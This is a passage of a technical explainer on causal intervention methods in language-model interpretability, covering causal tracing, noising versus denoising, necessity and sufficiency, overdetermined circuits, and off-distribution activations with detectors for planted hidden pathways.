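| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

Activations in GPT-2 don't depend on later words, so the clean activations at "The Eiffel Tower" are identical in the first and third prompts. The difference between layers 16 and 20 must therefore come from how later positions use those activations, from the random noise, or from how the software selects a layer. It cannot mean that the model looked up the fact in a different place. These are only a few examples, but rewording a second fact, about the Space Needle, also moved the selected layer by four.

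A model may not retrieve a fact at any single location. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) searched for the smallest set of layers that a subject's representation must pass through for the model to recall a given fact. Most of these minimal paths skipped some layers, and several different paths could retrieve the same fact. If this is right, the peak of a trace may identify only one of several routes.

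### Tracing with a fitted constant instead of noise

To avoid the drawbacks of noise, Li and Janson used optimal ablation on the subject, replacing the embeddings of all its tokens with a fitted constant. They fitted the constant on 60% of their factual prompts and tested it on the rest. On the test prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The constant lowers the probability more because, unlike noise, it removes everything that identifies the subject.

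They measured recovery as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\; P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{restored}})]}{\mathbb{E}[P_{\text{clean}}] - \mathbb{E}[P_{\text{corrupted}}]}$$

so a component gets no extra credit for pushing the answer above its clean probability. Restoring five attention layers at the last position of the prompt gave clearer results with the constant than with noise:

| Restored attention layers | Recovery with noise | Recovery with the fitted constant |
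|---|---|---|
| Best window of five | 20.2% | 42.6% (layers 30–34) |
| Windows centred on layers 15–23, average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With the constant, attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% when restored alone, so the effect could be located without a window. The sharper contrast does not prove that the result is more accurate, because Li and Janson fit the constant to bring the restored run close to the clean run, which could favour high recovery. But this would not explain why recovery fell in the middle layers. That fall suggests that the small positive effects seen there with noise were largely caused by the noise.

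### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

In a mixture-of-experts model, several experts contribute to each block's output, so restoring the block does not show which expert matters. Lu and colleagues restored blocks at the last position of the prompt, and chose a layer and an expert on one set of 128 facts before testing them on another. To restore one expert $e$, they first measured its contribution $c_e$, which is the block's output minus the output with that expert suppressed. They then added the difference between its clean and corrupted contributions to the corrupted block's output:

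$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{corrupted})$$

In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, restoring the whole block at layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.901. Restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.463, or 51.4% of the block's effect, a much larger effect than that of the other experts active on the same prompts. But restoring expert 69 did not make the right answer the model's top prediction for any fact.

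Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight experts for each token, gave a different result. Restoring the block at layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.457, but restoring the selected expert raised it by only 0.099, less than restoring the other active expert did on average. Restoring the two active experts together recovered 0.303 more than restoring randomly chosen pairs. Similar recovery from restoring a block can therefore depend largely on one expert in one model and on a pair in another. Lu and colleagues state that these effects do not identify where the model stores knowledge. Each expert read a clean stream that already contained the output of earlier layers.

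Masked diffusion models let every position attend to every other, including later ones. Park and Jo added eight blanks after each prompt and traced the probability of the answer at the first blank, in a single pass. They found the same two regions in LLaDA and Dream as in ordinary language models: early-to-middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token, and upper-layer attention at the answer. But the peaks at the subject were lower. On facts where the models were about equally confident, LLaDA's peak was 18–57% as high as Llama-3-8B's, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as that of Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was initialized from.

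They infer that diffusion models spread the recall of facts over more layers and positions. The peaks may also be lower because every position can attend to every other, which gives corrupted information more ways around a restored position. The lower peaks alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Park and Jo also compared tracing with editing, one window of layers at a time. In LLaDA, recovery and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, recovery fell after the early-to-middle layers, but editing success did not follow the same pattern. The LLaDA correlation compares averages over many facts, so it cannot show whether tracing one fact reveals the best layer for editing it, and it does not contradict Hase and colleagues. Park and Jo chose the layers for their own edits by measuring directly where editing worked.

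## What breaking and restoring show about necessity and sufficiency

Researchers also call restoring clean activations "denoising", because it is the reverse of noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain that behaviour.

### Defining the two claims

Let $m_{\text{clean}}$ and $m_{\text{corr}}$ be the average scores of the clean and corrupted runs on a task. For a component or set of components $S$, $\text{recovery}(S)$ is the normalised recovery score from causal tracing, computed from average scores. The matching score for noising is

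$$\text{loss}(S) = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{clean}}(S \leftarrow \text{corr})}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corr}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{clean}}(S \leftarrow \text{corr})$ is the score of a clean run in which the activations of $S$ come from the corrupted run. $S$ is necessary if its loss reaches a chosen threshold, and sufficient if its recovery does. The experimenter overwrites only $S$, so everything else starts out clean in the necessity test and corrupted in the sufficiency test, and later components then respond to the change. With zero or mean ablation, the necessity test replaces the activations of $S$ with zero or their mean, and uses a baseline score, such as the score from guessing, in place of $m_{\text{corr}}$.

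Claims of necessity and sufficiency depend on the task and its measure, the inputs, the replacement value and the threshold. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) gives an example where the replacement value matters. A probe read BERT's activations to detect machine-written text from six generators. Replacing the activations of a selected set of neurons with their averages lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the generators, so the set seemed unnecessary. In a patching test that kept activations within BERT's normal range, the same set appeared partly necessary.

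The inputs and the threshold matter too. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, prompts containing 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse. The count changed the model's preference between two answer words by some amount $\Delta$, measured as a logit difference. They looked for attention heads that caused this change, and scored each set of heads by

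$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

$\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the change that remains after zeroing the heads. $\Gamma$ is the change caused by replacing their outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite count. This version of recovery also penalises overshooting.

The thresholds were 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery. When the Bs came first, a single head passed both tests, although the whole effect was only 0.24. When the Cs came first, even 12 heads, the most the search allowed, failed because they reached only 0.66 for removal. They would have passed at a threshold of 0.65. When Li and colleagues selected eight heads on one ordering of the symbols and tested them on another, recovery ranged from −0.84 to +0.89. A negative score means that the replacement moved the output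 away from its target. But some results carried over to quite different inputs. Ablating eight heads selected on symbol prompts lowered accuracy on questions about written reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

### AND, OR and additive gates

Suppose component C reads components A and B, and C's output is the output of the model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built three such circuits using ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

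$$\text{AND: } C = \text{ReLU}(A + B - 1), \qquad \text{OR: } C = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - A - B), \qquad \text{additive: } C = \text{ReLU}(A + B)$$

In the clean run, A is 1 and B is 1, except in the additive circuit, where B is 1.5. In the corrupted run, both are 0. The table shows the output after each intervention.

| | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
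| Noising B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising B | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Denoising C | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

In the AND circuit, noising any component destroys the output, so noising finds all three. Denoising finds only C, because restoring A or B alone leaves the other corrupted. In the OR circuit, denoising finds all three components, but noising finds only C, because A and B can each replace the other. Testing components one at a time therefore misses redundant parts under noising and jointly required parts under denoising.

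In the additive circuit, A contributes 40% of the output and B contributes 60%, so both tests detect both components but show only a partial effect for each. With a threshold of 50% of the output, B counts as both necessary and sufficient, while A counts as neither. With a threshold of 30%, both components count as necessary and sufficient, although neither can produce the full output alone.

Noising A leaves A corrupted and B clean, which is also the result of denoising B. So for these circuits

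$$\text{loss}(A) = 1 - \text{recovery}(B)$$

and finding A fully necessary is the same as finding that B alone restores nothing. This relation need not hold when one component feeds into another, since restoring the later one also brings back the results of earlier work.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" if both embeddings are present at that position.

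```
"Nobel" --> head --> neuron --> "Prize"
                       ^
"Peace" ---------------+
```

Suppose the corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Noising either of the two embeddings, the head or the neuron destroys the answer, so all four are necessary. Of the four, only the neuron brings the answer back when restored. Restoring the head supplies "Nobel", but the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace".

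Restoring the neuron works because its clean output was computed from the head's output and both embeddings. A late component can therefore be sufficient to restore a behaviour even though earlier components are necessary for it.

Heimersheim and Nanda also count the connections involved. Path patching changes the value one component passes to another, while every other component that takes input from the first still receives its old output. Restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron brings back "Prize", because the head then computes its clean output and passes it to the neuron. But an experimenter who noises every other connection must leave three clean: these two and the one from the head to the neuron, which would otherwise carry a corrupted value. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that successful denoising identifies a cross-section of a circuit, which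 can be much smaller than the whole circuit, while noising identifies components that belong to the circuit.

Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look the same when an experimenter patches whole components. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or A may have a direct connection to the output while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal.

### Sufficient to restore and sufficient alone

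A restored component can use everything that the corruption left intact. In the Nobel example, changing only one of the two words gives different results:

| Corrupted prompt | Noising these destroys the answer | Denoising any one of these restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Two random words | Both embeddings, head, neuron | Neuron |
| Random word, then "Peace" | "Nobel" embedding, head, neuron | "Nobel" embedding, head, neuron |
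| "Nobel", then random word | "Peace" embedding, neuron | "Peace" embedding, neuron |

If the corrupted prompt keeps "Peace", restoring the head is sufficient to recover "Prize", although the head still depends on the intact "Peace" embedding and on the neuron. If the corrupted prompt keeps "Nobel" instead, the head's output is the same in both runs, so neither test detects the head even though the circuit needs it.

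Saying that a component is "sufficient to restore" a behavior is a weaker claim than saying it is "sufficient alone". Li and colleagues note that their interventions left the rest of Pythia-410M running, so recovery does not prove that the heads they tested form a sufficient subnetwork. Testing that requires ablating everything outside the proposed set.

### What the corrupted prompt tests

Noising and denoising both test only the differences between the clean and corrupted prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several changes to the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre tests where the model handles the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian keeps the fact the same and tests where the model represents the language. Changing the ending from "in the city of" to "in the country of" tests what determines which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls.

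Their corruptions for the IOI task show how fine these distinctions can be. The clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the answer is "Mary".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Expected answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Alice | The name of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position |
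| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the names, and whether one is repeated |

A head might signal only the position where the repeated name first appeared. In the clean prompt, the repeated name, "John", comes first. The repeated name also comes first in "Mary and John … Mary", so the head gives the same output in both runs and patching it has no effect in either direction. In "John and Mary … Mary", the repeated name comes second, so patching the same head may have a large effect.

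A broad corruption changes more of what a behaviour depends on, so noising finds more components. Restoring a single component is then less likely to bring the behaviour back, because other required information is still missing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend small changes when looking for components, and a wide range of changes when checking whether a proposed circuit is complete.

### Overdetermined causes

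The OR circuit is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that are each sufficient. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the logic of ablation to the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that an event E depends causally on an event C if E would occur if C occurred and would not occur if C did not. Ablation tests the second condition.

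Mueller illustrates the difficulty with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it breaks. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock caused it to break. *Representation in large language models* (2025) applies the point to activations, which may have played a causal role even if changing them leaves a model's behaviour the same.

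Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which one cause prevents another from acting. Suppose A produces the behaviour and suppresses B, which would take over if A were missing. In the clean run B is inactive. The tests then give these results:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Noising A | B takes over, and the behaviour survives |
| Noising B | No change, since B was already inactive |
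| Noising A and B together | The behaviour fails |
| Denoising A | The behaviour returns |
| Denoising B | No change, since B's clean activation is inactive |

Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find A but miss B. That is true only if B makes up for only part of A's effect, as backup heads in language models usually do. If B compensates fully, noising misses both, and denoising finds only A. Mueller also recommends injecting high activations into inactive components, which could reveal B. But this may also make a component produce the behaviour when it normally plays no part in it, so a positive result doesn't show what the component does on ordinary inputs.

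In 2024 Mueller noted that researchers had not yet found simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, where the effects of several components usually add up. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a case that comes close. The researchers studied six neurons behind a pattern labelled "an + vowel". They ablated the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except some that are always active, tested all 64 combinations of the six on 100 prompts, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

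| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 4.56 |
| The strongest neuron alone | 0.68 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The strongest neuron alone recovered 86% of the difference between keeping none and keeping all six, but the other five did almost as well without it as all six did. Ablating one neuron at a time would therefore have made all of them look unimportant. Not every group of neurons in the study was this redundant. In a group of neurons that copy text from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

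Testing every combination is practical for six neurons but not for whole models. The attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs but about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Testing all the pairs would find heads with one substitute, but could miss a group of three heads in which any one is enough. Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time, as a compromise.

### Whether a component matters, how, and whether others would do

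Even when an ablation has a clear effect, it reveals little about what the component represents. *Causal Abstraction* describes an ablation experiment with three variables: the input, a switch for whether the component is ablated, and the output, which depends on both. The switch has only two settings, so it cannot represent the different values that a concept could take. Ablation can therefore test whether a model uses a concept, but not how the model uses it.

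Replacing an activation with one from another prompt can test more than zeroing it can. Suppose an experimenter runs a model on a prompt whose answer is "Mary", but replaces one head's output with its output from a prompt whose answer is "Anne". If the model now answers "Anne", the head probably carries information about which name to give. Zeroing the head could at most have shown that the answer "Mary" depended on it.

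Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a patching effect does not show that a component is necessary or that it is the only mechanism for a behaviour. They call a set of components sufficient if changing it shifts the model's average output, which is a weaker requirement than restoring the behaviour. They call the set necessary for a particular input if the output would have been different had the experimenter ablated the set, with certain other things held fixed. They recommend testing in both directions as a practical step towards establishing necessity.

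Necessity is easier to test in neural networks than in most sciences, because an experimenter can rerun exactly the same input. The result still holds only for that input and the value chosen to replace the component's activation.

Their objection about uniqueness is harder to answer, because a set can be sufficient, and contain nothing superfluous, without being the only such set. *ApproxBrain* (2026) examined a simulated nervous system that controls walking, in which earlier work had identified 148 neurons as sufficient. Removing any one or two of them left a set that was no longer sufficient at the same tolerance for error. But when the researchers ran their best search seven times from different starting points, five runs reached a set of 148 neurons. Three of those runs found the published set, and the other two found different ones.

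### Combining both directions to identify gates

Since noising and denoising miss different parts of a circuit, comparing their results can show how the parts combine. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for important connections between components, once with noising and once with denoising. They then labelled each connection as follows:

| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|
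| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | Additive |

They applied this rule with three existing search methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and leaves each one out if the output hardly changes. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection with all the others in place. EdgePruning trains a mask that determines which connections to keep.

On the OR circuit, noising with EAP finds neither A nor B, since each compensates for the other. ACDC removes whichever connection it tests first and keeps the other, which has then become essential. EdgePruning also keeps one, and the mask's starting values determine which.

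Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on the IOI task, on completing a range of years with a later year, and on choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject. They ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections that differed between the resulting circuits. For the IOI task, the table shows how much larger this difference was, on average, with noising alone than with both directions combined.

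| Connections in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Combining the directions therefore made the results more consistent, especially with EdgePruning, where the improvement was 8–10% of the circuit at each of these sizes. Removing a combined circuit from the model also harmed performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. But keeping only the combined circuit did not reproduce the model's behaviour significantly better. Both results occur because one branch of an OR gate is enough to preserve its output, so destroying the output requires removing every branch.

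The labels also fit what researchers already believed about the IOI task. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, induction heads needed connections from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. Chen and colleagues took these functions from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues and did not use them to assign the labels, so the agreement supports the method.

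As a further check, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for additive gates. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. The single-connection results partly repeat the noising test that produced the labels, so the comparison between removing one and removing two is more informative.

The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the denoising search keeps too few, it misses additive connections, which then look like AND connections. If it keeps too many, additive connections can look like OR connections. Chen and colleagues kept the noising circuit at 100 connections, varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140, and found that the labels were most reliable when the sizes were about equal. But when the sizes are equal, the numbers of AND and OR connections must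 be equal too, because the two circuits share all their additive connections, so the method cannot show which kind is more common.

The choice of measure can also make an additive gate look like an AND or OR gate. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and A and B each add 4 to the logit difference in favour of the correct answer. The table shows what happens when an experimenter restores only A or only B.

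| Logit difference in the corrupted run | Recovery in logit difference | Recovery in probability | Apparent gate by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50% | 87% | OR |
| −6 | 50% | 13% | AND |

A and B contribute the same amounts in both rows, and only the starting point differs. Chen and colleagues searched using KL divergence, which is also nonlinear in the logits, so some of their AND and OR labels may come from the measure rather than from how the components combine.

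## Why a replaced value can mislead the components that read it

In the AND, OR and additive circuits, component C handles a replaced value just as it handles a normal one. This is less certain in a trained network. Training shaped each component to respond usefully to the activations that normally reach it, but an intervention can create activations that no input produces. The component's response to these activations can change the model's answer.

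### How normalisation spreads a change

In many recent models, normalisation does not subtract the mean, so it divides the residual stream by its length, apart from constant factors. Suppose component A writes (4, 0) to the stream and component B writes (0, 3).

| Output of A | Residual stream | Length | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, (4, 0) | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Replaced with an average of (3.5, 0) | (3.5, 3) | 4.6 | (0.76, 0.65) |
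| Zeroed | (0, 3) | 3 | (0, 1.0) |

B writes the same vector in all three rows, but zeroing A raises B's share after normalisation from 0.6 to 1.0. A later neuron that responds only when the second entry is above 0.8 is silent in the normal run and active after the ablation. If the model computes a logit difference as five times the second entry, zeroing A raises it from 3 to 5, although A wrote nothing about the answer. (The same rescaling can offset damage, which is one way a model appears to repair itself.)

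If a component's output is at right angles to the rest of the stream and supplies a fraction $f$ of its squared length, zeroing that output multiplies everything else by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - f}}$$

For A, $f$ is 16/25 and the factor is 1.67. A component that supplies 1% of the squared length gives a factor of only 1.005, so this effect is usually small for a single head but grows when an experimenter zeroes many components at once. Zeroing A can instead lower B's share, from 1.0 to 0.6, if a third component writes (−4, 0) and so cancels A in the normal run. Kadem and Zheng list normalisation among the reasons the effect of removing one head can depend on which others are present.

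The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are an extreme case. If one entry of the stream is 2,557 and the other 4,095 are about 0.3 in size, the smaller entries have a combined length of about 19. Zeroing the large entry makes each of the others about 130 times as large after normalisation. This may partly explain why zeroing such activations ruined the model while fixing them at their averages did no harm.

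### Combinations and averages that never occur

A replacement can be an ordinary value for its component and still conflict with the values around it. Suppose components A and B both output +1 when the subject of a sentence is singular and −1 when it is plural, and a later neuron computes

$$\text{ReLU}(B - A - 1)$$

In normal runs A equals B, so the neuron is inactive. If an experimenter runs a singular sentence but replaces A's output with its output from a plural one, A is −1, B is +1, and the neuron outputs 1. Both values are common in normal runs, but they never occur together. A neuron that is inactive on every training input receives no gradient, so training doesn't make its output useful, and it may add something arbitrary to the stream when it does become active.

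Zeroing A would not activate this neuron, because $1 - 0 - 1 = 0$. A replacement value that is less natural on its own can therefore be less disruptive, depending on what later components compute.

An average may be a value that never occurs in a normal run. Suppose a component represents the twelve months as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 5. Neighbouring months are 2.6 apart, but the average is the centre of the circle, which is 5 away from every month. If twelve later neurons each respond to the area around one month, exactly one is active in a normal run, and none is active when the experimenter uses the average. The average is neutral if the rest of the model treats this as "no month", as the experimenter wants, but the model may instead produce something meaningless.

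### A proof that mixing natural activations can leave the natural region

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that copying part of one natural activation into another can create an unnatural one. In their simplest case, the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take two activations from the disc, $c + u$ and $c + v$, and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. The distance of the result from the centre is

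$$\sqrt{u_1^2 + v_2^2}$$

which can be greater than $r$. With $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, it is $r\sqrt{2}$. For a disc of radius 5 around the origin, the natural points (5, 0) and (0, 5) combine into (5, 5), which is 7.07 from the centre.

The paper's general theorem covers any number of coordinates. If combining coordinates from different points in a region always gives another point in the region, then the region contains every combination of values that each occur somewhere in it. We can build any such combination by starting from a point with the chosen first value, copying in the second value from a point that has it, and so on. Every step stays inside the region, so the final combination is in it too. If the region is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

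Neural activations rarely fill such a box, because components that read the same input produce related outputs. But the theorem guarantees only that some mixtures fall outside the set of activations that occur, and these may be few. If activations are spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5% of random mixtures fall outside it. The share is higher when the coordinates are closely related. In the example with singular and plural subjects, half of the mixtures are combinations that never occur.

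Grant and colleagues also examined three common methods in language models: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and copying a learned direction from one run to another. All three produced activations that differed more from natural ones than natural samples differed from each other. They do not conclude that earlier results from these methods are wrong.

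### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An off-distribution activation matters only if it changes what later components do, and Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it does not. For example, if the next component reads only the sum of two entries, changing (3, 1) to (8, −4) moves the activation a long way but has no effect on that component, because the sum is still 4.

In a transformer, fewer changes are harmless in this strict sense, because other components may read the first entry alone and normalisation depends on the length of the whole vector. Here the length rises from 3.2 to 8.9, so the sum after normalisation falls from 1.26 to 0.45.

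A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a neuron, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this can happen. It reads four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and answers "A" if the sum of three units is above zero:

$$\text{unit 1} = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
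$$\text{unit 2} = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad \text{unit 3} = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

Classes A and B each have two natural activations. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
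| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds in both cases. In the first it works through unit 3, which no natural activation turns on, and in the second it works through unit 1, which the network also uses for class A. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would count both as evidence about how the network recognises class A.

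Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the altered activation back onto the natural region of class A, and they report that the effect then disappears. In this network, though, the projection also cancels the second intervention, which used a normal unit. It moves both altered activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A, where all three units are zero and the network no longer answers "A". The projection fails because this average is itself a value that never occurs.

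Tests in one context can also miss a divergence that changes the network's output in another. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third output, "C", and a context signal that favours it. After the intervention on the first B case, the network outputs "A" when the signal is 0.5 but "C" when it is 0.9, although a signal of 0.9 would never produce "C" in a normal run.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway does not matter if a researcher only wants to show that adding a vector makes the model answer "A", since the vector does have that effect. But it undermines the claim that the model normally uses the vector's direction to recognise class A.

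### Testing the detectors with planted pathways

A simple safeguard would be to measure how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, fits a normal distribution to each component's activations and flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean is more than 2. This distance combines the number of standard deviations along each direction. The library then labels a flagged activation pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs, but a genuine effect could easily get that label. The distance threshold is also low for long vectors. An ordinary activation with 768 independent entries has a distance of about 28, so a threshold of 2 makes sense only if the distance is rescaled.

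Such detectors are difficult to evaluate because nobody knows which interventions in a real model succeed through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting the pathways themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were subject–verb agreement, where "The keys near the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and gender, where "The king from Paris said that" should be followed by "he".

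Each configuration added 24 units to a layer above the intervention. A unit measured how far the normalised stream $x$ pointed along some direction $u$:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any of their prompts, so the planted units were inactive on all of them and the model's behaviour did not change. An intervention that pushed $u \cdot x$ above $b$ would activate the unit. They then repeated the intervention with the planted units switched off to see whether its effect had depended on them. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success when it produced the intended answer with the units on but not with them off.

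The pathways varied in how visible they were. In one version, the planted units wrote directly to the output. In two others, they pushed either one existing neuron or 64 of them, which could drive those neurons outside their usual ranges. In the fourth, "in-range" version, the units pushed 128 neurons but kept each within its usual range, so only the combination was unusual.

The interventions included copying whole activations, adding differences between averages, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction in activation space such that copying the value along it from one run to another changes the answer as predicted.

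Liu and Chen scored each detector by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the gender task, the distance from the altered activation to its nearest natural neighbour had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, because the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's decision, while genuine successes often need a larger change. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82 across the two tasks.

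### Looking downstream

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the intervention. They first recorded the normal range of every later MLP neuron at the final position, using natural runs that gave the same answer. Then they repeated the intervention while clamping each neuron to its range, layer by layer, and measured how much of the logit difference (LD) disappeared:

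$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median of } |LD| \text{ on natural prompts}}$$

For example, if the intervention gives a logit difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical natural value is 3, the score is 1. A harmless divergence leaves the later neurons in their normal ranges and scores 0.

The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models. For the last column, Liu and Chen moved the later activations towards similar natural ones before clamping, to catch unusual combinations.

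| Task and planted pathway | Nearest-neighbour distance | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, neurons outside their ranges | 0.21–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Gender, in-range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| Agreement, neurons outside their ranges | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Agreement, in-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

The high scores for clamping result partly from how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success, which is by switching the planted unit off. A planted unit that never fires on natural prompts has a normal range of zero, so clamping it is almost the same as switching it off. They treat these results as a basic check that the detector works. The in-range rows are the harder test, and simple clamping did poorly on them except for agreement in GPT-2. Projection helped in both Pythia models and for agreement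 in Qwen2.5-7B, but it stayed near chance on gender in GPT-2 (0.57) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.48).

Interventions optimised by an algorithm were especially likely to use planted pathways. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with out-of-range pathways, those pathways supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of its successes on the gender task. Gradient descent optimises for any direction that changes the answer, and the planted pathway was often easier to use than the model's own. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural later activity reduced the share of successes that relied mostly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, and the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

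### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models and counted the successful interventions in which clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, these made up at most 0.8% of successes for any standard method on any task, and in Qwen2.5-7B there were none.

They also ran a restricted version of DAS, which could not use the direction that ordinary DAS had found or the directions in which the activations varied most. If the model's own signal lay only in the excluded directions, any success would have to come from somewhere else. In Pythia-6.9B, when they excluded the ordinary DAS direction and just one direction of greatest variation, restricted DAS succeeded on 24–33% of examples. None of its 2,232 successes depended on out-of-range activity, so the signal probably extended beyond the excluded directions.

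In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successful interventions on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender failed the clamping test with one direction of greatest variation excluded. All of these failures came from interventions at the final token. The neurons involved were active in normal runs, but the intervention drove them outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody planted the pathways and clamping can exaggerate dependence if later layers react to it.

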